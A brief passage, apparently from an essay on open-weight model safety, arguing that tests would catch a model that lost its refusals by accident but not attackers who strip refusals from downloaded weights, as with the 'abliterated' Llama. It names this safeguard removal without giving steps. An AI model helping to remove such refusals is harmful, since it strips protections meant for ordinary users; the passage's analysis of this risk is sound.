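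Such tests would protect ordinary users from a model that had lost its refusals by accident. They would do little against an attacker, who can download the original weights and remove the refusals on purpose, as the makers of the "abliterated" Llama did.
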